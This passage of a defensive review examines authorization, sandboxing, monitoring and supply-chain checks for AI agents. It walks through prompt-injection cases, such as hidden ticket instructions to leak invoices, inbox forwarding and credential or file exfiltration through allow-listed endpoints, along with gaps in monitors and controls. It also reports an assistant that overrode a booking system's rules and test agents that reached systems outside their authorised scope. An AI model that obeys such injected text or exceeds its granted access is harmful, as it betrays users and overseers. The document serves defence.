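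OAuth scopes are too broad to authorize individual actions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that uses the user's request to determine which specific actions to permit, such as transferring a certain amount to a certain person. The paper reports that PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and in a separate OpenClaw deployment. PAuth's developers ran these tests themselves, and real requests can be vaguer than benchmark tasks. *Authorization Architectures* warns that PAuth's division of a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

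In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object to hand-written policies because they require security expertise, and to putting a language model in charge of confinement because that gives no rigorous guarantee. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders OAuth scopes by which ones contain others. It then uses an integer program, an optimisation over whole-number choices, to find the set of permissions with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan, and the user approves the set.

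But a plan may not have a single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima* notes that Google lists several scopes for some operations, any one of which is enough, and leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose one acceptable scope lets an agent read every file, and another lets it read and change only the files it created. Neither contains the other, so someone has to decide whether wide reading or narrow writing is the greater risk. MiniScope makes that choice through the weights it assigns, but *Incomparable Minima* points out that it doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique.

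### How Progent writes and updates a policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model write the policy but use ordinary software to enforce it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. A policy for the bug ticket might look like this, in simplified form:

```
allow   read_file           when path is inside "invoicing/"
allow   search_reports      when project == "invoice-export"
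allow   open_pull_request   when branch == "fix-date-export"
forbid  write_file          when path is inside "invoicing/keys/"
```

Progent checks "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The same call under the same policy always gets the same result. By default, Progent sends the agent an error that explains the refusal, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A rule can also end the run or send the decision to the user.

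An agent often learns what it needs only after it has started. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy develops as follows:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
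3. The agent looks up the Slack name. The model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient, and Progent accepts the change automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The policy-writing model may also be fooled at step 4 and propose a rule for sending email. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when:

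*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the update is an expansion, and Progent requires approval.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% when GPT-4o ran both the agent and the policy writer. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that hides unneeded tools but doesn't check their arguments. It blocked fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work, because a tool like `send_email` was either available for every recipient or hidden.

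These headline figures provide little evidence about the solver. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, so the solver never stopped one. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything hostile. That policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified them either.

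Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. The coding agent has to edit the invoice export, so a policy for the ticket must let it write to that file. The agent needs no additional permission to follow the hidden instruction to leak invoices.

### When the policy writer has read the attacker's text

The first Progent policy is reliable partly because it is based only on the user's request. Later versions depend on web pages, emails and tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that adversarial text in a tool result could lead the update mechanism to relax its own constraints.

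Shi and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the policy update into two steps. First, a model decides whether the policy needs changing, based on the request and the tool call but not the result. A model reads the result and drafts a new policy only if a change is needed. The draft can still be wrong, in which case the guarantee depends on whoever reviews policy expansions.

The bug ticket creates an earlier problem. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless, but here the prompt contains the customer's words from the start. If the policy writer treats those words as Dana's request, an attacker can influence the first policy. It would be safer to write that policy from Dana's assignment and the ticket type, without the customer's description. The policy would then be less precise, because the description identifies the code that needs changing.

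*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a similar approach with CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. At the start of a task, before the repository's text or any tool output is available, CapScope turns a prediction of what the task will need into an upper limit on permissions. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the permissions it requests for the sub-agent must fall within that limit.

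A fixed limit will sometimes be wrong even without an attack. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models were asked to work out which permissions a task needed. They left out some necessary permissions and included others that were sensitive or unused. Making the models more cautious might remove the unnecessary permissions, but it would probably also remove more of the necessary ones.

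### Two permitted actions that leak data

A customer-support agent may need to read customer records and send email to do its job. An attacker could submit a support request with a hidden instruction to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. If the policy covers each tool separately, it allows the lookup and then the email.

Checking each call separately misses tool chaining, where the harm comes from the combination of calls. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, and recommends checks that take the earlier steps into account.

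One option is to prohibit certain combinations of actions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes building an agent's permissions from three sources. The agent's role sets the maximum, a classifier selects what the current task needs, and company policy rules out dangerous combinations. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly an attacker manipulates the agent. But banning the support agent from reading records and then sending email would also stop it from answering a customer's question about her own account.

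The combination may also be spread across several agents. One agent can read the records, a second can summarise them and a third can send the summary, even though no single agent has a suspicious set of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses such combinations before deployment. The analysis can identify where a company needs approvals or narrower permissions, but it doesn't monitor the agents while they run.

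### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a more precise way to decide whether an action is allowed. It attaches a label to data, applies the same label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the data leaves. The idea goes back to Denning's lattice model, which defines which classes of information may flow to which others.

In the simplest version, the label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two items, the result may go only to people on both lists:

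readers(combined) = readers(first) ∩ readers(second)

Suppose only Lee and the support staff may read Lee's record, and only Amara and the support staff may read Amara's. The agent can read Lee's record and email Lee about it. If it reads both records and writes a summary, only the support staff may read the summary, so the enforcement point blocks an email to Lee. It blocks an email to the attacker in either case, because the attacker may not read either record. The agent keeps its tools for reading records and sending email, and it can still answer ordinary questions.

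Labels can also record who might have influenced the data, so rules can block harmful actions even when they disclose nothing secret. For example, a rule can refuse any payment whose account number came from an untrusted email, since the account may be a criminal's.

Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to a database because a model mixes everything in its prompt, and an outside program cannot reliably tell which passages influenced a given sentence. The safe choice is to give the output every restriction attached to anything in the prompt. But after the support agent has handled a dozen customers in one session, it could send almost nothing to anyone. Starting a fresh prompt for each customer helps. Rules for removing labels also help, such as one that lets the agent send a customer a ticket number whatever else it has read, but each is another rule an attacker could exploit.

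Two systems from 2025 deal with this differently. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, plans the steps of a task from the user's request, before untrusted data can affect them. If the user asks for a summary of invoices, a payment request inside one invoice can appear in the summary but cannot add a payment step. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and updates the labels as the agent works.

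Shi and colleagues, who are arguing for their own system, say that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal architecture and affects how well it completes tasks, while FIDES requires someone to label the data sources in advance. Both drawbacks would apply to the bug ticket. The coding agent has to read crash reports to work out what to do next, which is difficult if it must choose all its steps beforehand. Its repository also contains a lot of third-party material, so labelling it would take a lot of work.

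*Authorization Architectures* describes two other systems of this kind. SEAgent uses graphs of information flow to counter privilege escalation. GAAP tracks where a user's private data goes, even if the user doesn't trust the company that runs the model.

Labels still don't cover cases where someone is allowed to see each item but not what the items reveal together. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, location history and contacts might infer a relationship that appears in none of them. The review describes limiting this kind of aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

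### Language models as the decision point

The systems above use language models only to write policies, if at all, and ordinary code decides whether to allow each call. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents make that decision. It tests this in a simulated military coalition, where drones, sensors and command systems in five network zones request access to one another's data.

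An orchestrating agent takes the role of the policy engine in NIST's zero trust architecture. It can call on eight specialists, each of which retrieves relevant rules from its own policy collection. Three are core agents, covering identity, certificates and threats. The other five are supporting agents that look at matters such as device health, logs and data policy. The orchestrator first consults the core agents that bear on the request, and a denial from any of them ends the matter. Otherwise it consults the relevant supporting agents and combines all the answers into a trust score:

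*T* = Σ *cᵢsᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

Each agent *i* supplies a trust score *sᵢ* and its confidence *cᵢ* in that score, both between 0 and 1. The orchestrator grants access if the overall trust score *T* reaches the destination's threshold, which is 0.85 for the classified network in the paper's example. It can then issue a token, and it repeats the evaluation every ten minutes during the session.

Roy and colleagues tested this on 160 synthetic requests and report 95.0% accuracy. The system wrongly granted three requests and wrongly refused five. (The published results add up to 78 requests it should have denied and 82 it should have allowed, while the text gives 80 of each, but the accuracy is the same either way.) They also wrote the same policies as plain if-then rules, which got all 160 right.

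Speed was a larger problem. The rules took 0.7 milliseconds to evaluate a request, while the agents took between 46 and 134 seconds on a machine without a graphics processor. Roy and colleagues accept that the prototype is too slow to make decisions in real time. They expect graphics processors to speed it up, but didn't test that.

Their case for using agents is that fixed rules miss new kinds of attack and administrators take time to update them. The comparison doesn't test this claim, because the requests contained only conditions that the rules already covered. A fairer test of the agents would include requests that no existing rule covers.

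The more serious objection is that an attacker can also deceive the system that decides. Each specialist agent puts request details and retrieved policy text into its prompt, so a hostile sentence in a device name or policy document could influence the decision. Roy and colleagues list prompt injection as a limitation they didn't test. They argue that a compromised agent can at worst deny access, since it cannot grant access alone, but their own results make this doubtful. When a drone presented a cloned certificate, the certificate agent approved it as validly signed, and only the identity agent noticed that the certificate was already in use elsewhere. If someone had deceived the identity agent, neither core agent consulted would have objected.

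The scoring formula can also let high scores outweigh a serious warning. If three agents each report a trust score of 1 with a confidence of 1, and a fourth reports a score of 0.2 with a confidence of 0.5, *T* is 3.1 / 3.5, or about 0.89, and the orchestrator grants access to the classified network. All the specialists also share one Llama 3.1 model, so text that fools one has a good chance of fooling others. Language models may still be useful for flagging strange requests that the rules allow. If they can only add a refusal or a question, a deceived model causes a delay or a missed warning, and the fixed rules still apply.

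### Asking a person

A decision point can also pause the call and ask someone. This helps when the person knows something that isn't in the policy. Dana may know, for example, that the team plans to replace its date-handling code next week, so the agent shouldn't add a new package for it now.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so few needed review. But someone reviewing policies for an experiment has more reason to read them closely than a developer who wants to finish a ticket.

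*Authorization Architectures* argues that users who are asked to confirm actions too often start approving them without reading, and that tired users also grant broad permissions to avoid further questions. The review doesn't measure either effect.

Progent's automatic-approval setting behaves like a user who always clicks "yes", so it shows roughly how much careless approval helps attackers. Attack success on AgentDojo was 1.0% in that setting, compared with 0% under careful review. The small difference is encouraging, but it depends on the policy-writing model rarely proposing a malicious expansion. An attacker who knew that the user approved everything would target that model. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on users who make mistakes and report that Progent still gave meaningful protection.

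The usual way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo. *Authorization Architectures* suggests three tiers. An agent can do low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log entry. Medium-risk operations go through a policy check at the server. External messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and deployments need fresh approval from a person. The review adds that some actions should be forbidden whatever their risk score, such as sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval.

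A tool's name does not always show whether its effects can be undone. The crash-report search changes nothing in the error-tracking system, but if an agent includes a customer's bank details in the search phrase, nobody can take them back. Approval at the last step can also come too late for the approver to make an informed decision. If an agent has spent an hour preparing a payment, the person who approves it sees a finished form and may not learn that the account number came from an email.

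The review recommends that a request for approval show the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced it. The person deciding should be able to approve the operation once, edit it, narrow the permission or refuse. The organisation also needs enough reviewers. *Trust Is Not a Score* warns that a permitted call may depend on more human review than the organisation can provide, and proposes a separate veto over the whole task for such cases.

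For the bug ticket, a sensible policy might require Dana's approval only for adding the date-handling package. She can confirm that the fix needs such a package and that the agent didn't get the package's name from the customer's text, but she can't tell from an approval screen what the package will do once installed.

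## Containing a running agent and checking its behaviour

Suppose Dana approves the date-handling package and its install script is hostile. Or suppose the package is fine, but the agent obeys the hidden instruction in the customer's ticket. In both cases an attacker can now use the agent's access, and the damage depends on what the agent can reach.

Security engineers plan for this by assuming breach. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes zero trust as presuming that attackers are already in the network and designing to minimise the damage. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar advises companies to accept that an attacker will at some point take over the language model itself, and to rely on controls outside it. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, assumes that someone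 will eventually lure an agent into malicious behaviour and that the agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any defence.

Each of the usual controls limits one kind of harm and leaves another:

| Control | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Process and file isolation | Reading or damaging files elsewhere on the machine | Damage inside the workspace; misuse of permitted services |
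| Network segmentation | Moving on to other internal systems | Attacks on the systems the agent has to reach |
| Outbound allow-list | Sending data to unknown addresses | Leaks through an approved address |
| Secrets kept away from the model | Theft of keys and passwords | Misuse of the access they give |
| Short-lived environment | Malware that waits for the next task | Anything saved to memory or a lasting disk |
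| Fast revocation | Further actions once someone notices | Everything the agent did before that |

### Isolating processes and files

A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network connections a program can reach. The coding agent's sandbox might hold a copy of the repository and the build tools, but nothing from Dana's home directory. A malicious install script could damage that copy but couldn't read her SSH keys.

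The strength of a sandbox depends on what separates it from the rest of the machine. A container shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

These options also differ in how quickly they start. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) list startup times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 200 for gVisor, 100 for Firecracker (a small virtual machine) and 6 for Sandlock, their own tool. Agents run many short commands, and at 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would take about nine seconds of every minute.

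Sandlock is fast because it uses restrictions built into the Linux kernel and has no separate system to start. Before a program runs, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules, such as which folders the program may read. When a decision depends on details that appear only at runtime, such as the address a program wants to contact, Sandlock sends the request to a supervisor process. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the program can't swap in a different address after the check.

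Coding agents have no common standard for isolation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, found five that run every command in a Docker container. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the operating system's sandboxing features, while mini-swe-agent just runs each command in a separate shell process. McKerchar says that most agent products include some kind of sandbox, but it is often off by default.

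A good sandbox can also reduce the number of approvals people have to give. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also saw users pay less attention as requests piled up. It then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the workspace and blocks the network by default, and permission requests fell by 84%.

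The sandbox has to be in place before the harness reads anything from the project. Claude Code used to load a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could include a command to run. A developer who opened a stranger's repository could run the stranger's command without having agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read the settings only after the user accepts the folder as trusted.

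Isolation also covers only the actions that pass through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it calls through an MCP server. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the code it generates in a virtual machine, but local MCP servers run outside it, partly because some need to reach databases on the user's computer.

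A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service it is supposed to use. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The assistant acted through the booking system, so protecting the files on the user's computer wouldn't have prevented any of this.

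Stronger isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. Companies install endpoint detection software on their computers to look for suspicious processes, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. McKerchar wants endpoint detection on every machine that runs an agent, so a company may have to accept weaker isolation to see what its agents are doing.

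In 2026, test agents at more than one AI developer reached systems outside their authorised scope, so a company shouldn't rely on a single barrier to contain an agent.

### Network segments and outbound limits

Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones and puts an enforcement point at the edge of each, so an attacker who takes over one machine can't move freely to the next. The coding agent's zone might allow connections to the repository, the identity provider and an internal copy of the package registry, but not to the billing database. CISA presents microsegmentation as an addition to other controls, since an attacker can still use whatever connections the zone permits.

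The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and giving agents no write access to logs. Without write access, a hijacked agent cannot erase the record of what it did.

Segmentation mainly protects internal systems from each other. An outbound allow-list limits where data can go outside the company by naming the outside addresses the agent may contact. Anthropic saw the need for one in a February 2026 exercise, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine steps, told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped,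 either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of reach.

An attacker can still steal data through an approved address. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on its allow-list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the workspace could contain hidden instructions along with the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The allow-list permitted the upload, as designed, because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that rejects any request to its servers without the session's own token.

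Wang and Zheng make a similar argument about lists of network addresses and port numbers, and want rules that also cover the type of request and the path on the site. A rule could let the coding agent download packages from a registry but not publish them. To enforce this on encrypted traffic, Sandlock has to decrypt it, so the sandboxed program must trust an extra certificate. Without decryption, Sandlock can check only the destination.

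A strict list of allowed sites also hinders useful work, since an agent that researches a bug may need a website nobody thought of in advance. McKerchar warns that keeping lists up to date for many agents takes real effort. He suggests logging traffic first to learn what is normal, then adding alerts for large uploads and newly registered sites.

Another option is to split the task. The "lethal trifecta" in McKerchar's title is Simon Willison's phrase for an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted text and can communicate with the outside. Sandlock can run a task in stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access. For the bug ticket, one stage could summarise the crash described in the customer's message, and a later stage could fix the code. But the summary might still contain the attacker's instruction. Anthropic warns that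 a main agent may trust such text more than the original, because it came from another of the company's agents.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

A program that can read a key can leak it, so the best place for a key is somewhere the model and its generated code can't reach. Agyn, the open-source platform from Benkovich and Valkov, arranges this each time an agent starts:

1. A user sends a message. The platform works out which agent should handle it and fetches the secrets for that agent's tools.
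2. The platform requests a new network identity for this run, in the form of a certificate.
3. It starts a group of containers. The main one runs the agent, and each MCP server has another, with its own files and processes. Each secret goes only into the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's.
4. When the agent connects to an internal service, the certificate identifies it before any application code runs. The network refuses every connection that a policy doesn't explicitly allow.
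5. After five minutes without activity, by default, the platform stops the containers and deletes the identity.

The key for the error-tracking service isn't in the coding agent's container, so an injected instruction to print every password the agent can find won't reveal it. A compromised MCP server can't read the agent's files or those of other MCP servers.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services, though they report no attack tests. The design makes credentials harder to steal, but a hijacked agent may not need to steal them. It can have the MCP server make a harmful request, and the server will attach the key as usual.

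Anthropic moved to a similar design for its hosted agents. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, generated code originally ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have helped, but the company didn't want to rely on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with one. It now keeps the tokens for MCP tools in a vault, and a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the right one for each call. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can also use the service with Vercel's sandboxes, whose firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave.

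McKerchar warns that if the agent writes the whole request and such a proxy just adds the key, a hijacked agent may be able to send the key to an attacker's address. He proposes a sealed tool, where the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, and a separate process sets the address and adds the key. The agent can then use only services that someone has already set up. McKerchar found no project that provides the full design. He recommends starting with the three to five most sensitive services, such as payments and identity management.

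### Short-lived environments and revocation

Deleting the sandbox after each task removes any program that a hostile package installed there to wait for a later task. Anthropic does this for code that Claude runs in its chat product, where each session has a temporary file system.

Agents that work on longer projects need to save data between sessions, and an attacker can plant malicious content in it. Agyn deletes its containers but keeps the agent's disk and conversation history, and reattaches them when the next message arrives. The new run gets a fresh certificate, but its disk may still contain a file that an attacker tampered with in an earlier session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory, project instructions and working files. McKerchar advises companies to log every write to an agent's memory as a security event.

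Sandlock partly solves this for files, because it can hold back a command's file changes until the command finishes, then apply or discard them. If the coding agent ran the package's installer this way, someone could see what the installer changed before the changes reached the workspace.

When a company discovers that an attacker has hijacked an agent, it has to stop the running process and withdraw the agent's access. Deleting the agent's certificate isn't always enough, because a service may keep accepting a signed token until it expires, which would be up to ten minutes for Dana's token. Cowork receives a limited token for each session, which the company can revoke without affecting the user's login.

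Many organisations apparently can't disable a compromised agent this quickly. Nitin Pillai of the security vendor Appgate named this as one of three gaps in current deployments, according to MeriTalk's report from an industry event on zero trust. Appgate is developing a kill switch that would automatically quarantine an agent when its behaviour departs from normal. A false alarm could shut down an important system, so organisations might still want a person to decide in critical cases.

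Access that an agent keeps after finishing its work can also cause trouble. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* warns of "lingering access" when an organisation is slow to decommission an agent, and calls for ways to restore the last safe state. An organisation can restore a database if it has a backup, but it can't take back an email the agent has sent.

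### How AEGIS checks an agent's behaviour

An automatic kill switch needs a way to detect that something is wrong. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for AI agents on shared supercomputers, compares what an agent does with a list of what its task allows. This check, which they call behavioural attestation, produces signed evidence, collected while the agent runs, that the agent has stayed within its declared limits.

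Each agent starts with a constraint profile, which covers five areas:

- which files it may read or change, and how much data
- which addresses it may contact, and how much it may send
- which tools it may use
- how long it may run, with how much memory and on which machines
- whether it may share data with other projects or agents

A user can write the profile by hand or start from a template for a common kind of job. A language model can also draft one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the software that schedules work on the supercomputer, so an attacker can't substitute a looser profile.

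AEGIS observes the agent through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (2025), an earlier monitoring system, chose eBPF because eBPF can observe an agent where it interacts with the outside world. AEGIS attaches to six calls, which open a file, read data, write data, connect to an address, send data over the network and start a program. The agent can't avoid these calls by wording its plans differently, because it needs them to act on the machine.

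By default, a collector on each machine produces a signed evidence bundle every second, containing the files accessed, the amounts of data moved and a hash of the process's state. The collector sends the bundle to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also sends random challenges so that collectors can't delay their reports, and it records its decisions in a tamper-evident log.

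The response depends on the verdict:

| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Minor violation | Slow the agent by limiting its processor time and memory |
| Moderate violation | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe violation | Suspend the job |
| Critical violation | End the job and revoke its credentials |

The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, AEGIS can raise an alert about a possible hidden channel, even if neither agent has broken its own file rules.

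### Four attacks on AEGIS

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack. In the first, a shared data file contains hidden instructions. In the second, another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder on the same machine. The third uses a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent places data in a shared location for another agent to send out. The researchers ran each attack three times on a real machine and ran scripted versions in a separate test program.

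| Attack | Detected on the real machine | Median time to detection | Median bytes sent before detection | Bytes stolen in the scripted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned shared file | 3 of 3 | 500.27 ms | 68 | 68 |
| Instructions from another job | 3 of 3 | 500.13 ms | 50 | 50 |
| Compromised tool | 3 of 3 | 500.19 ms | 519 | 519 |
| Two agents working together | 3 of 3 | 500.19 ms | 503 | 521 |

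The detection times are similar because Li and colleagues started each attack halfway through a one-second interval, so AEGIS waited half a second for the next bundle. Detection took about 50 milliseconds with a bundle every 100 milliseconds, and five seconds with one every ten seconds. At the default setting, an attack that began just after a bundle would go unnoticed for about a second, and responding takes more time.

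In the scripted versions, every attack stole its data, and the last two columns show that almost the same amount left the real machine before AEGIS raised the alarm. The byte counts are small mostly because the test attacks tried to steal very little. On a 100-megabit connection, an attacker could send about six megabytes in half a second, which is enough for a large customer list.

Li and colleagues used the four scripted attacks to test which parts of AEGIS mattered. With everything switched on, it caught all four. Without its list of known injection phrases, it caught three and missed the compromised tool. That list is off by default, so three of four is the fairer result for the basic system in this test. Removing any one of the data limits, the detection of sensitive files or the comparison between agents also let one attack through. A profile that only restricted file paths caught none.

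Each check therefore caught an attack that the others missed, which supports using several. It also means the result depends heavily on which four attacks the researchers chose, and a fifth kind might get past every check.

Four other defences did worse on the same scripted attacks. A filter for sensitive data leaving the network, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks, while a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. Li and colleagues built these defences themselves and tested each one alone, so the results don't show how AEGIS compares with several of them configured well and used together, as this section advises.

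The system adds little overhead. At the default interval, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Monitoring caused a 24% slowdown in a test that only opened files and a 28% slowdown in one that only read them, but Li and colleagues treat these as worst cases.

### No false alarms in 42 actions

A false alarm from AEGIS can end a job that has been running for days. Li and colleagues report no false alarms across six ordinary workflows with 42 actions, including some difficult cases, such as an agent that came close to its data limit. But these workflows were scripted traces in the test program, and none involved a real agent choosing its own actions.

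Forty-two actions are too few to establish a low rate. If each action has the same chance *p* of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^42. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of that result comes from:

(1 − *p*)^42 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.07

The true rate could therefore be about 7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cause about 70 false alarms a day.

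The actions probably aren't independent either, because those in one workflow share a task and a profile. Counting each of the six workflows as a single trial gives (1 − *p*)^6 = 0.05, so a false alarm in up to 39% of workflows would be consistent with the data. The real rate may be far lower than either figure. Li and colleagues write that false positives are still possible despite the result. A site considering AEGIS could run it for a few weeks with the responses switched off and count the alarms.

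### Harm within the profile

The main limitation Li and colleagues state is that AEGIS can be no better than its profile. If the profile mistakenly leaves a folder unrestricted, reading that folder isn't a violation. Templates and language models can save work, but Li and colleagues still want a person to review profiles where security matters most. A tight profile may also cause false alarms when an agent does its job in an unexpected but legitimate way.

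AEGIS also acts only after the first violation, so it can stop an agent from sending a second file but not the first. Li and colleagues suggest shorter intervals or direct blocking for the most sensitive resources. For the coding agent, the sandbox and outbound allow-list would do the blocking, and AEGIS would monitor whatever they let through.

The evidence is reliable only if the kernel is uncompromised. AEGIS assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the kernel, the collector or the scheduler. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock and *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF monitor, make the same assumption about the kernel. A virtual machine would put a second barrier between the agent and the host's kernel, but a monitor on the host might then be unable to observe what happens inside the virtual machine.

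System calls also reveal little about purpose. They show that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not the user's request or the earlier conversation. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents' actions, therefore recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for controls that have this context, although it rates kernel monitoring as the hardest kind to bypass. AgentSight recovers some of this context by reading the agent's messages to the model provider before they are encrypted, which gives the monitor access to everything in them, including private data.

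The invoice leak from the bug ticket would get past all of these controls. The sandbox and the profile both have to allow changes to the export code, and the agent opens its pull request through an approved connection, with a credential it never sees. The invoices would leak only after monitoring has ended, if someone merges the change and customers start using the new export. By then, the agent's container and certificate no longer exist.

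## Inspecting model files, packages and binaries before use

Dana approved the date-handling package without seeing its code. The company can learn more by inspecting the package before the agent installs it. Model files need the same inspection. If the company downloads an open model from Hugging Face to sort incoming tickets by product and runs it on its own servers, just loading the file can run a stranger's code, depending on the format.

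A signature check takes a moment and an automated scan takes seconds, but according to Apvrille and Nakov (2025), fully understanding one malware sample takes one to ten days. A company therefore has to run the quick checks on everything and save full analysis for a few suspicious items.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. If a company records a package's hash when it first reviews the package, the installer can refuse any copy whose hash doesn't match. Python's package installer, pip, has a mode for this, which NVIDIA says can help protect against tampering and lookalike package names.

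A signature also identifies the signer. A model usually comes as several files, such as the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), and an attacker needs to change only one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which a manifest lists the hash of every file and one signature covers the whole manifest.

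A publisher that signs models with a long-lived key has to keep that key safe for years. With the signing service Sigstore, the publisher doesn't need a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher's training pipeline proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, where the publisher can look for signatures it didn't authorise.

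When the company loads its ticket-sorting model, the check goes like this:

1. The loader collects the model files, the signed manifest, the certificate and the proof that the signature is in the log.
2. It checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore's authority and names the identity the company expects, such as the publisher's release pipeline.
3. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the manifest.
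4. It hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest. If anything differs, it refuses to load the model.

An attacker can obtain a valid certificate in their own name, so a check that accepts any valid signature will accept the attacker's. The company has to know in advance whose signature to expect. NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue and offers its certificate for download. A company that uses this certificate should keep its own copy, because an attacker who controlled the download service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together.

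A build record identifies a package's source repository and the platform and workflow that built it (SLSA, 2026). In SLSA, a common framework for these records, Build Level 2 requires a hosted platform to produce and authenticate the record, so an attacker who registers a lookalike package can't make its record point to the real repository. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing identity.

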